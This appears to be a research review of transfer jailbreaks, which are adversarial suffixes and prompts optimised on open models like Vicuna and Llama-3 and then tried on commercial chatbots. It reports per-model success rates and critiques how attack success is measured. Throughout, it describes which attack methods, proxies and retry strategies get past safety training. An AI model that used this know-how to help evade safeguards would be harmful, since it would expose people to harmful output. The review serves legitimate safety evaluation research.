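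*The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of the conflict inside models. The study tested a jailbreak that exploits a model's tendency to continue text, and examined attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Switching off certain heads made the jailbreak succeed more often, and switching off others made it succeed less often. In the Llama model, the jailbreak normally worked on 16.0% of AdvBench requests. Amplifying three of the heads that support refusal cut this to 4.4%, while amplifying three that support continuation raised it to 64.2%. The experiment used one kind of jailbreak, and GCG suffixes may act on different heads.

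Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models would not solve the problem, because the conflict lies in the training goal. RLHF commonly includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, so it trades safety against the original model's behavior. This is a good reason to doubt that scale alone will help, but it does not show that the tradeoff must leave models vulnerable. Qi and colleagues greatly reduced the effect of a supplied opening by training a model of the same size on a few hundred unusual examples, with little loss of usefulness.

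### Where the proxy objective fails

The search uses an affirmative opening as a proxy for a harmful answer, but a model may agree and then say nothing harmful. Wei and colleagues needed a separate category, "unclear", for replies that were neither refusals nor on topic, such as instructions for a bath bomb in response to a question about explosives. A loss computed only on the opening cannot distinguish such replies from real successes, and they also make successes harder to count.

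A model may also begin to comply and then change course. The loss covers only the opening, so the search does not favor suffixes that keep the model complying. *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (2026) found a clear case of this in a harmless setting, using GCG to make models accept facts planted in a document, including facts that contradicted what they had learned. With one choice of target text, models sometimes gave the planted answer and then argued that it was wrong. Cases with lower loss, which the search scores as better, failed more often.

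The same work looked for a counterpart to the "Sure" opening, a few words that would commit a model to accepting the document, and found none. For short answers, the successful instructions raised the probability of the planted answer itself and left later words almost unchanged. In longer replies, the planted fact typically first appeared around the 22nd token, too late for a goal set on the opening words to reach it. An affirmative opening is a good target for jailbreaks because safety-trained models tend to either answer or refuse from the first words, but it is not a general method for controlling what a model writes.

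The loss can also be misleading when two models comply in different words. In the earlier example of a model trained to decline requests for poems, the search might aim at a reply that starts with "Here". With some suffix, the proxy starts with "Here" 60% of the time. A second model does so only 5% of the time, but starts with "Certainly" 70% of the time and then writes the poem. The first-token loss is 0.51 on the proxy and 3.00 on the second model, although the second model complies more often. The wording of refusals also varies between models. Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize", while Gemma began 96.7% with "I am unable".

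The loss on the proxy is therefore only a rough guide to how well a suffix will work on the target. When Zou and colleagues ran a search with four proxy models, transfer improved while the loss was falling quickly, then got worse as the loss levelled off. They suspected overfitting, meaning that the suffix had become too closely adapted to the proxies.

Gupta and colleagues tested GCG suffixes on models that had not been used in the search. Some successful attacks produced answers in the expected style, beginning with "Sure", but others produced detailed harmful answers that opened quite differently. The researchers concluded that the suffixes acted as a general "instruction override" and did more than force one first word. This fits Zou and colleagues' original idea that a model can be put into a state in which it will comply. It also fits a more modest explanation, in which the suffix reduces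 the chance of refusal and each model then begins its answer in the way its own training makes most likely.

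## How often do prompts built on open models work on commercial ones?

In the first large test, success depended mostly on the target model. Using suffixes optimised on small open models, Zou and colleagues in 2023 got harmful answers from GPT-3.5 on up to 87% of requests and from Claude 2 on about 2%. Later studies report success rates from 0% to 90% for a single prompt on a commercial model. These studies used different proxies, prompts, requests and judges, so comparing their results by date does not show whether commercial models have become safer.

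### The 2023 experiment

Zou and colleagues made three suffixes for this test, each optimised over 25 harmful requests. They used the 7-billion- and 13-billion-weight versions of Vicuna as proxies for two of them. For the third, they added two versions of Guanaco, another family of chat models built on Meta's LLaMA. They then attached the suffixes to 388 requests not used in the optimisation and sent them to five commercial models. The table gives the share of requests each model complied with.

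| Target | Request alone | One suffix | Any of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The "one suffix" column shows results for the suffix optimised on all four proxies. In the last column, a request counts as a success if any of four attempts worked: each of the three suffixes alone, and all three joined.

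The model listed as "Claude 1" was Claude Instant, a cheaper and faster model than Anthropic's main one. For PaLM-2, the researchers sampled eight answers to each prompt and counted a success if any complied, whereas they set the GPT and Claude models to give the same answer every time. This inflates PaLM-2's rates compared with the others. For Claude 2, the two attack columns represent seven and eight successes out of 388 requests.

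GPT-4 complied with 31 of the requests without a suffix, so the single suffix added about 21 percentage points to its compliance rate. The Claude models and PaLM-2 refused every request without a suffix, so all of their compliance came from the suffixes.

Extra attempts helped less than simple arithmetic would suggest. On GPT-4, the four-proxy suffix succeeded on 29.1% of requests and the better of the two Vicuna suffixes on 34.5%. If these two had failed independently of each other, at least one would have worked on

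$$1 - (0.709 \times 0.655) \approx 54\%$$

of requests. All four attempts together reached only 46.9%. The suffixes must have tended to fail on the same requests, which means that GPT-4 guarded some subjects or wordings better than others, whichever string came after them.

Some failures were unrelated to safety. Joining the suffixes raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 to 79.6% but lowered it on GPT-4 to 24.2%, because GPT-4 more often misread the long string and replied with a request for clarification. One of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, and nearly all of them then succeeded. This isn't pure transfer, because the researcher was adapting to the target's answers, but it shows that a patient attacker could exceed 86.6%.

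Adding Guanaco to the search appears to have greatly increased the success rate on Claude 1, where the better Vicuna suffix had reached only 2.6%, and slightly reduced it on GPT-4. But the experiment included only three suffixes, so the differences may be due as much to which strings the search happened to find as to the choice of proxies.

Other passages of the paper give slightly different totals. The introduction gives "up to 84%" for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 together, and an overview of the results gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4. The table's figures are the safest to use, since the paper explains how each column was calculated. The differences don't change the overall result that GPT-3.5 was very easy to attack this way, Claude 2 was very hard, and the other three were in between.

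### Better on the proxy, worse on the target

For each search, Zou and colleagues kept the suffix with the lowest loss on the proxies. That suffix may not have transferred best, because in the four-proxy search, transfer peaked about halfway through and then got worse while the loss kept falling slowly.

The researchers suspected that the suffixes had overfit to the proxies. There were only four proxy models, all related, so they shared many quirks that a suffix could exploit.

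Late in the search, further reductions in the loss bring only small gains. If the loss for one request on one proxy falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the probability of the affirmative opening rises from about 82% to about 90%, but the suffix already worked on that proxy. The search still accepts any replacement token that lowers the total loss, including one that gains a few percentage points on the proxies by relying on a quirk that the target lacks. The loss doesn't measure whether the replacement makes the suffix less effective on other models.

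An attacker working offline cannot tell from the loss when transfer peaks, because the loss keeps improving both before and after that point. The attacker could find the peak by sending test prompts to the target, but that activity would no longer be hidden.

The evidence comes from a single search, and Zou and colleagues wrote only of "potential" overfitting. If overfitting did occur, the same searches could have achieved higher transfer rates than those in their table.

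### The suspicion about Vicuna

GPT-3.5 was the easiest of the five targets to attack, and Zou and colleagues suspected that this was related to Vicuna's training on ChatGPT's answers. Training one model to imitate another's answers is called distillation, and in image recognition, attacks often transfer much better between distilled models than between independent ones. If they were right, GPT-4 and Claude 2 may have resisted the attacks better than their predecessors partly because they were less like Vicuna, and safety would have improved less than it appeared.

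The table only partly supports this suspicion. Vicuna had not learned from Claude or PaLM-2, yet the four-proxy suffix worked more often on Claude 1 (37.6%) and PaLM-2 (36.1%) than on GPT-4 (29.1%). Any advantage therefore applied to GPT-3.5 and not to OpenAI's models in general. The suffixes made on Vicuna alone fit the suspicion slightly better. The better of them worked about 34% of the time on each of the GPT models and 2.6% of the time on Claude 1, but it also worked 31.7% of the time on PaLM-2.

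Zou and colleagues said the real test would be to distil Claude or GPT-4 in the same way and see whether attacks on those models improved. In one related comparison, suffixes they optimised on LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's answers transferred better, on average, than suffixes optimised on the other proxies they tried. Because that average covers a group of targets, it suggests that these models are good proxies but doesn't show that they are especially good for attacking Claude.

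Claude's low rates may also have a simpler explanation. Anthropic's chat website seemed to filter out some prompts before the model answered, although the programming interface did not. The paper's most prominent success on Claude 2 relied on both the suffix and a hand-written exchange that the researchers had used first to prepare the model.

### Transfer to later commercial models

Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, reported much higher rates on newer models, using only one proxy, the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama-3. They used a new method called IRIS to make 50 prompts, each for a different AdvBench request. They then picked the prompt that worked best across those 50 requests and tried it once on each of 50 new requests. On GPT-4o, it succeeded for 76% of the new requests. OpenAI's reasoning models,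 which work through a problem at length before they answer, resisted the prompt somewhat better, with success rates of 54% on o1-mini and 66% on o3-mini.

Choosing the prompt on one set of requests and scoring it on another is good practice, because a prompt that was selected by luck will do worse on the new set. But with only 50 requests, each result has a margin of error of roughly 13 percentage points in either direction, so the six-request gap between o1-mini and o3-mini may be due to chance.

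With the same proxy, requests and judge, the best suffix from ordinary GCG succeeded on 20% of requests on GPT-3.5, 2% on GPT-4o and none on GPT-4. Two years earlier, Zou and colleagues had got 47.4% on GPT-3.5 and 29.1% on GPT-4 with a single GCG suffix.

The poor transfer to OpenAI may be explained by how badly GCG worked on the proxy, Llama-3. Suffixes used there on the requests they were made for succeeded only 2% of the time, and even the best of the 50 worked on just 18% of requests, so there was little success to transfer. Vicuna was a much easier proxy to attack, so a search on it could find more effective suffixes. OpenAI knew about the attack and may also have defended against it, but not simply by blocking the known strings, because Huang and colleagues generated new ones.

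The 76% on GPT-4o also needs some unpacking, because the prompt behind it was not a string of gibberish. That version of IRIS starts from a passage that a person wrote, and then optimises it. Huang and colleagues tested other combinations on GPT-4o, all with Llama-3 as the proxy:

| Method | Starts from hand-written text? | Success on GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | No | 2% |
| IRIS with GCG | No | 22% |
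| AutoDAN, an earlier method | Yes | 56% |
| IRIS with AutoDAN | Yes | 76% |

IRIS added 20 points in both cases. The two methods that start from hand-written text scored 54 points higher than their counterparts. The text probably explains much of that difference, but it may not explain all of it, because the methods also search in different ways. A persuasive passage might have worked on GPT-4o without any proxy. The 76% therefore measures how often a prompt finished on Llama-3 works on GPT-4o, but we can't tell from it how much the work on Llama-3 contributed to that success.

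The same prompts succeeded less often on the 200 requests of *HarmBench*, as scored by that benchmark's own judge. Their success rate fell from 76% to 56% on GPT-4o, from 54% to 43% on o1-mini and from 52% to 26% on GPT-4, but hardly changed on GPT-3.5, where it was 88%. Because both the requests and the judge changed, it is unclear which caused the drop. An apparent input filter on the o1 models also rejected some of the prompts before they reached the model.

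### JailBound

In the widest recent comparison, *JailBound* (November 2026), Wu, Wang and colleagues optimised prompts on one open model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and tried them on 45 others, nine of them closed. Their success rate was 17.5% on Claude Opus 4.5, 32.9% on GPT-5.1 and 47.5% on Google's Gemini 3 Pro. On open models it ranged from 24.0% to 67.7%. Closed models were more resistant on the whole, but the two groups' rates overlap a lot, and Gemini 3 Pro was more vulnerable than many small open models.

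These prompts also started as complete jailbreaks rather than bare suffixes. A language model trained for the purpose wrote 169 of them, using tactics such as invented scenarios and persuasion, and the search then altered them. Wu and colleagues recorded how often the unaltered prompts worked on each open model, so readers can see how much the search added.

| Target | Before optimisation | After optimisation on Qwen2.5-14B |
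|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 12.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.4% | 41.2% |
| Vicuna-7B | 39.6% | 64.8% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 23.8% | 24.0% |
| GLM-4-9B | 34.5% | 33.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | not given | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | not given | 32.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not given | 47.5% |

On Llama-3.2-1B, optimisation on the proxy roughly quadrupled the success rate. On Llama-3.2-11B and GLM-4-9B, it did not raise the rate, and the language model's initial prompts can account for every success. Without the initial prompts' success rate on the closed models, we can't tell how much of Claude Opus 4.5's 17.5% success rate comes from transfer. It could be most of it or none.

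When Wu and colleagues ran the search directly on Llama-3.2-1B, the prompts succeeded on that model 25.2% of the time, half as often as prompts made on Qwen. This is surprising, since full access to the target should give an attacker an advantage. The most likely explanation is that the search worked poorly on the small model, as GCG's search did on Llama-3. A direct search can miss better prompts, so its success rate is not an upper limit on the transfer rate.

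The study also adds to the evidence on overfitting. The transfer rates above are averages over two versions of Wu and colleagues' search. One version succeeded more often than the other on the proxy (71.6% against 48.4%) but less often on each of the 45 other models. On Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, it scored 13.7%, against 21.3% for the other version. The researchers suggest that the prompts most successful on Qwen had become too specific to it. They did not test this, and the two versions differ in what they search for, so the comparison is less direct than following one search over time. The result is still consistent with the 2023 finding and covers far more target models.

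Closed models come with safeguards besides their own training, such as input filters, and Wu and colleagues did not try to separate the effects of the two. They offer filtering, model size and differences in safety training as hypotheses for the low success rates on closed models.

The closed models in *JailBound* date from 2025 or earlier. *For Research Purpose Only* (He and Li, 2026) tests a newer one, GPT-5.6 Sol. On 50 AdvBench requests, four existing attacks scored 0% and a new one scored 38% or 36%, depending on the judge. These results don't measure transfer from open proxies, because none of the five attacks optimises its prompts on an open model. OpenAI's filters also blocked two of the four existing attacks before the model could respond, so the 0% scores for those two reflect the filters rather than the model.

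### One model, many rates

GPT-4o is the best place to see how much the choice of test matters, because several studies used it as a target.

| Study | Prompt | Tries per request | Success on GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | GCG | 1 | 2% |
| Huang and colleagues | GCG | 50 | 2% |
| Luo and Han | GCG | 15 | 15% |
| Wu and colleagues | Model-written, then optimised | 1 | 36.3% |
| Huang and colleagues | IRIS, *HarmBench* requests | 1 | 56% |
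| Huang and colleagues | IRIS, AdvBench requests | 1 | 76% |
| Huang and colleagues | IRIS, AdvBench requests | 50 | 86% |

The IRIS rows are for the version that starts from hand-written text. The GPT-4o results range from 2% to 86%, and most of that spread must come from differences in the prompts, the requests, the number of tries and the judges, which don't always agree with each other. The developer may also have updated GPT-4o between tests, but updates are unlikely to explain so wide a range. A difference of 20 or 30 points between two models in two different studies is therefore weak evidence that one model is safer.

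The number of tries matters more for some attacks than for others. Going from one GCG suffix to 50 raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 from 20% to 70% but did not change the rate on GPT-4o. With more tries, the success rate of IRIS on o1-mini rose from 54% to 88%. Limiting how often a user can retry a refused request would therefore help a company a lot against some attacks and not at all against others.

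The reported transfer rate also depends on which suffix a study uses. On one version of the open model Mistral, GCG's best transfer rate was 22% when Huang and colleagues used each suffix only on the request it was made for. When they used the best of 50 suffixes on every request, the rate was 82%. Some of that gain is luck, because they picked and scored the suffix on the same requests. But fewer than one in ten suffixes worked broadly across requests and models, so a study that reports an average suffix will reach a very different conclusion from one that reports the best.

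Comparisons within a study are much safer, since the prompts and the judge stay the same. They give little evidence that each new model is harder to attack than the last. In 2023, GPT-4 resisted better than GPT-3.5, and Claude 2 far better than Claude 1. However, IRIS had a higher success rate against GPT-4o (76%) than against the older GPT-4 (52%). In *JailBound*, Gemini 3 Pro complied 47.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.2%, while the rates for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 were within a few points of each other.

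The ranking of companies has been steadier. Claude 2 had the lowest rate in 2023, and the three Claude models in *JailBound* had the lowest rates of the nine closed models, between 17.5% and 24.2%. Luo and Han also found that GCG prompts did worse on Claude Sonnet 4 than on GPT-4o. The three studies used different proxies and different kinds of prompt, so their agreement is unlikely to be an accident of one set-up. It doesn't establish whether the lower rates come from the models' training or from filters around them. Anthropic's models have not always had this advantage, since Claude 1 complied about as often as GPT-4.

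A low success rate may only mean that the attack was a bad one, as with the failed searches on Vicuna in June 2023. GPT-4 is the clearest case among the commercial models. Huang and colleagues tested it with prompts built on Llama-3, using the same 50 requests and the same judge for both attacks, and measured success rates of 0% with GCG and 52% with IRIS.

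## How far can reported transfer rates be trusted?

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. It depends on which requests researchers choose, how they build the prompts, how many answers they collect and how they judge them. Ordinary choices about any of these can change the ASR by tens of percentage points, even for the same target model.

### Three ways to score an attack

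ASR alone does not show how many requests the target would have answered anyway. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, therefore report the rise over the no-attack rate:

$$\Delta\text{ASR} = \text{ASR}_{\text{with suffix}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{without suffix}}.$$

A third measure compares the target with the proxy. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a systematic review of jailbreak research, define the transfer ratio as

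$$\gamma = \frac{\eta}{\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ is the success rate on the proxy and $\eta$ is the success rate of the same prompts on the target. A ratio of 1 means that the prompts work equally well on both.

These measures can disagree. As an example with invented numbers, suppose two research groups each test one attack on the same target, but with different sets of requests.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
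|---|---|---|
| Success on the proxy ($\alpha$) | 60% | 95% |
| Success on the target (ASR, or $\eta$) | 50% | 40% |
| Target's compliance with no attack | 35% | 5% |
| ΔASR | 15 points | 35 points |
| Transfer ratio ($\gamma$) | 0.83 | 0.42 |

Attack A has the higher ASR and the higher transfer ratio, but attack B changed the target's behaviour far more. The target would have complied with most of A's successful requests without an attack. Those requests raise A's transfer ratio, and A's low ASR on the proxy raises it further because that ASR is the denominator. If both groups had used the same requests, the no-attack rate would have been the same for both attacks, and ASR and ΔASR would have ranked them the same way. The problem therefore mostly affects comparisons between papers.

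ΔASR has limits too, because it can't rise far when a model already answers many plain requests. GPT-3.5 answered 56% of them in Luo and Han's test, so no attack could have raised its rate by more than 44 points. Meade and colleagues also record negative values as zero, which would hide a result like Claude Sonnet 4's in Luo and Han's test, where GCG prompts got fewer harmful answers than plain requests did.

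### What the judge counts

The simplest judge is a list of refusal phrases, which counts an attack as successful unless the answer contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry". Zou and colleagues used such a list in 2023. Meade and colleagues call this method brittle and instead used Llama Guard, a language model trained to detect harmful content.

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared several judges with human ratings. Five people rated 1,361 answers from four models on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully jailbroken). Matching refusal phrases gave scores that were 0.484 too high on average, and its ranking of the jailbreaks tended to run opposite to the human one, with a correlation of −0.39. The classifier from *HarmBench* had a bias of only 0.013 and a correlation of 0.82. The size of the bias depends on which jailbreaks are in the sample, so nobody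 can use it to correct the 2023 transfer figures, but rates from a good classifier deserve more trust than rates from a phrase list.

Language models also make mistakes as judges. Xu and colleagues compared several judges with human experts on 300 questions. The overall attack success rate according to Llama Guard differed from the human experts' rate by 8.3 percentage points, and the rate according to a model asked for a simple yes or no differed by 11.7 points. (They call this difference ΔASR, but it is not the rise over the no-attack rate.) Judges made some of these errors because they relied on words such as "sure". This matters particularly for GCG, because its search selects for those words.

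Judges can also miss harmful answers. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, found that changing only the style of the answers could raise a judge's miss rate by up to 24 percentage points.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for the effect of such errors. If $a$ is the true success rate, the expected measured rate for a single try is

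$$\text{measured rate} = \text{TPR}\times a + \text{FPR}\times(1-a),$$

where TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge correctly flags and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. In their example, two models have the same true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more harmful answers from one model and raises more false alarms on the other.

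False alarms distort the measured rate most when the true rate is low, as it often is in transfer tests. Suppose the true rate is 2%, and the judge flags 90% of harmful answers and 5% of harmless ones. The measured rate is then 6.7%, and most of the apparent successes are false alarms. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier finding that two common kinds of judge often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful answer, which rarely happened with other models. A comparison that uses the same judge for every company's models is still unfair if the judge misclassifies one company's refusals more often than the others'.

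### How many tries

A chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time, because the software picks tokens partly at random. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is $1-(1-p)^k$. At a 1% chance per try, 392 tries give a 98% chance of at least one success.

*Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (2023) reported a success rate of 89% for its own method on Llama-2-13B-Chat, against 31% for GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the new method produced 392 answers to choose from for each request, while GCG produced one. The two percentages therefore measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show which method is better.

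Repetition alone can produce harmful answers without any jailbreak. When Llama-2-7B-Chat was given 160 plain requests 50 times each, it answered 83% of them at least once in a way that the judge counted as harmful. An earlier study had reported 31% for the same requests with one try each. The 83% figure is so high partly because many of the requests were barely harmful; one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Even so, an attack that gets 50 tries should be compared with 50 plain tries, because comparing it with a single plain request overstates what the attack adds.

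In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) sampled ten answers to every prompt and calculated the average and highest scores. If one answer scores 0.9 and the other nine score 0, the average is 0.09 and the highest is 0.9. The highest score is more relevant when an attacker can keep trying, and the average when there is only one attempt. A transfer ratio makes sense only if the researchers count attempts the same way on the proxy and the target.

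Counting an attack as successful if any of several suffixes works similarly raises the rate, as it did for GPT-3.5 in the 2023 experiment. More tries also give the judge more chances to be wrong, which *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) lists among the unexamined threats to these evaluations. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, it has a 64% chance of recording at least one false success in 50 harmless answers.

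### Test requests and lucky runs

Many test sets are small. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) note in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that common test sets contain 100 to 500 requests and that researchers often use only 40 or 50 of them. Even with 75 successes out of 150, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%.

Near-duplicate requests make a test set less varied than its size suggests. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of the 520 requests in AdvBench ask for instructions for making a bomb, so how well a model guards this one subject is counted 24 times. Repetition also weakens tests on new requests. If researchers pick 25 requests at random for the search, there is about a 70% chance that at least one concerns bombs, and the remaining bomb requests are then counted as unseen. Meade and colleagues avoided much of this by using a subset of 50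 requests that other researchers had chosen for variety.

Results also vary between runs of the same search, so a paper should make clear whether it reports the average run or the best. The best run is relevant to security, since an attacker needs only one good suffix, but it overstates how reliably the method finds one. Meade and colleagues optimised three suffixes on a pair of Llama-2 chat models, and two of them got no harmful answers even from those models.

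Small differences in software also affect success rates. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG directly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several sensible combinations of chat formatting, token filtering and numerical precision. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and fell to 47% when they left out the system prompt. These were direct attacks, but the same choices affect the attack on the proxy in every transfer test.

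### Compliance without help

A response that isn't a refusal can still be useless. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate on GPT-4 for a jailbreak that translated requests into Scots Gaelic. The full answers they got were generally empty or incoherent.

Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, has 313 requests in six categories that the major providers all prohibit. Each has an answer that can be checked, and a language model grades the replies by this rule:

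$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}.$$

The refusal mark is either 0 or 1, and the marks for specificity and convincingness each run from 0 to 1. A vague reply that does not refuse might get 0.25 for specificity and 0.5 for convincingness, for an average score of 0.375. Checking only for a list of refusal phrases would count the same reply as a full success.

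Most of the 37 jailbreaks that Souly and colleagues tested scored poorly by this standard, usually well below the rates in the papers that introduced them. Two versions of GCG did well on GPT-3.5 but not on GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-70B. The models were still vulnerable, however. When Souly and colleagues took the best of the 37 jailbreaks for each request, the average score was at least 0.95 on all three models.

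"A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks" reports two tests of the hypothesis that jailbreaks make models less capable, both designed so that refusals would not affect the results. In one, Dolphin, a model trained to comply with everything, received jailbroken requests. In the other, GPT-4o answered 171 harmless exam questions with the jailbreaks applied. In both tests, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals tended to lower the quality of the answers most.

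Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss with questions that have known answers. They made Llama 3.1 models refuse mathematics or biology, either by instruction or by further training, then used jailbreaks to get answers and checked whether these were right. They define the tax as

$$\text{tax} = \frac{\text{normal accuracy}-\text{accuracy when jailbroken}}{\text{normal accuracy}},$$

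and count only the questions that the jailbroken model answered, so that refusals do not affect the result.

The 70-billion-weight model normally solved 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems. The most damaging jailbreak cut its accuracy by just over 90%, to about 8%. Cancelling the instruction to refuse restored normal accuracy, so the jailbreak caused the loss, not the refusal training. Jailbreaks with similar success rates often reduced accuracy by very different amounts. Nikolić and colleagues also reworded mathematics problems so that Claude 3.5 Haiku's own safety training made it refuse them. Two jailbreaks got answers over 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%.

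Newer models seem to lose less capability when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five benchmarks. The average loss was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but 7.7% for the more capable Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning effort. Nikolić and colleagues had found that larger Llama models did not lose less. The figures are not directly comparable, because the two studies used different jailbreaks and tasks, and Zhu and colleagues kept the best result from ten ways of asking each question. But even if an old success rate looks inflated because many of the answers were useless, a similar rate today may mean more harm.

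### Why commercial targets are hard to study

A transferred prompt may fail on a commercial chatbot because of a filter, a system prompt or an undisclosed patch against known suffixes, rather than because of the model's training. Outsiders do not know which of these are in place, so Meade and colleagues limited their main analysis to 13 open models.

If a filter blocks 60% of an attacker's prompts and the model complies with half of the rest, the measured success rate is 20%, the same as for an unfiltered model that complies with one prompt in five. A company measuring how well its product holds up can use the 20% figure in both cases. But for a researcher studying whether two models share a weakness, the first case is much stronger evidence of transfer. An attacker who got around that filter would also succeed far more often.

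Unannounced updates make the results hard to repeat. A later test under the same product name may involve a different model or a new filter, so a lower rate could mean that the first study was wrong or that the company fixed the problem. The judge can change too, and Souly and colleagues warn that evaluations graded by a hosted model may not be reproducible if its provider alters it.

### Transfer in the 2026 review

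Xu and colleagues measured transfer to open target models, whose weights do not change between tests. They built prompts with 13 attacks on four proxies (DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B) and tried them on Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B. Claude is not open, but many of the attacks need only the proxy's answers. Two automatic judges assessed the replies, and people settled the disagreements.

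| Attack | Average success on the targets ($\eta$) | Average transfer ratio ($\gamma$) |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-Adaptive | 43.4% | 0.46 |
| PAP | 35.8% | 0.90 |
| ReNeLLM | 32.3% | 0.43 |
| ActorBreaker | 30.6% | 0.62 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 30.0% | 0.65 |
| PAIR | 28.4% | 1.34 |
| Flip | 22.9% | 1.32 |
| Multijail | 19.2% | 0.95 |
| CodeAttacker | 18.0% | 0.42 |
| DrAttack | 11.4% | 2.62 |
| GPTFuzzer | 7.8% | 0.31 |
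| BON | 4.1% | 0.42 |
| CipherChat | 3.7% | 0.14 |

The highest average was about 43%, for an attack that combines a written prompt with a search over individual tokens. Xu and colleagues attribute its success to language models' shared tendency to continue from an opening such as "sure". They suggest that PAP and ReNeLLM transfer well because they present the harmful request as part of a harmless task, and different models' safety training covers such requests equally badly. Both explanations are plausible, and the first fits the evidence on affirmative openings, but the experiment tested neither. The table also omits results for plain requests, so readers cannot tell from it how much each attack added.

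DrAttack has by far the highest transfer ratio and one of the lowest success rates. Xu and colleagues think that ratios above 1 arise when the proxy has stronger safeguards than the target. A low success rate on the proxy exaggerates the effect, because the ratio is calculated by dividing by that rate. DrAttack worked on only 2.5% of requests when used directly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so if the prompts it made with Claude had worked on 10% of requests to other models, that proxy would have contributed a ratio of 4.

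In a separate experiment, Xu and colleagues used the same attacks directly on ten models and measured how evenly each attack's success was spread. If $\alpha_i$ is its success rate on model $i$, the concentration index is

$$\text{CIPA} = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\alpha_i}{\sum_{j}\alpha_j}\right)^2.$$

With ten models, the measure is 0.10 if the attack works equally well on all of them and 1 if it works on only one. The values ranged from 0.11 to 0.16. A low value shows that a method works on many models when the attacker can build prompts for each one, which is easier than making one finished prompt work on all of them.

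LLM-Adaptive's direct success rate averaged 57.7% across ten models, but varied widely. It exceeded 90% on six of them, including all four of the smaller or older ones, and was 5% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and zero on o1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-Max. Its 43% transfer rate comes from three open models, and there is little reason to expect a similar rate on commercial models that resisted the attack even when targeted directly.

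## Why can one text mislead models that were trained separately?

Most explanations of transfer start from the idea that models trained on similar data for similar purposes respond to inputs in similar ways, so an input that misleads one is likely to mislead another. The explanations differ over what the models share, and therefore over which attacks should transfer. Researchers first developed them for image classifiers, which are small enough that one researcher can train many and vary one thing at a time.

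### Useful patterns that people overlook

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that adversarial images often exploit real patterns in the data rather than accidents of one network's training.

They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. Suppose there are two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, so that the average of $y f(x)$ over the data is above zero. It is robust if it stays useful after an attacker has made the worst change $\delta$ that the rules allow:

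$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0.$$

A non-robust feature is useful but fails this test. Suppose a faint texture measures 0.1 in every photograph of a cat and −0.1 in every photograph of a dog, and an attacker can shift it by 0.2. The texture identifies the animal perfectly, yet the attacker can change any cat's texture to a dog's without a person noticing. Training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so the classifier will use the texture.

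The texture is a property of the photographs, so two networks trained on different cat photographs will probably both learn to rely on it. A change that reverses the texture will then mislead both.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly until a standard network put it in a chosen wrong class, then gave the image that wrong label. The new dataset looked mislabelled to people. The researchers then trained new networks on it and tested them on ordinary images with correct labels. If the alterations had only exploited meaningless quirks of the first network, the new networks should have learned nothing useful.

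Networks trained on the altered images scored well above chance. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, guessing gives 10% accuracy and ordinary training gave 95.3%. Training on the altered images gave 63.3% when the wrong labels were random, and 43.7% when each class was always given the same wrong label. The lower figure is the stronger evidence, because the visible content of those images consistently pointed to the wrong answer, and a network that learned from it would have done worse than chance.
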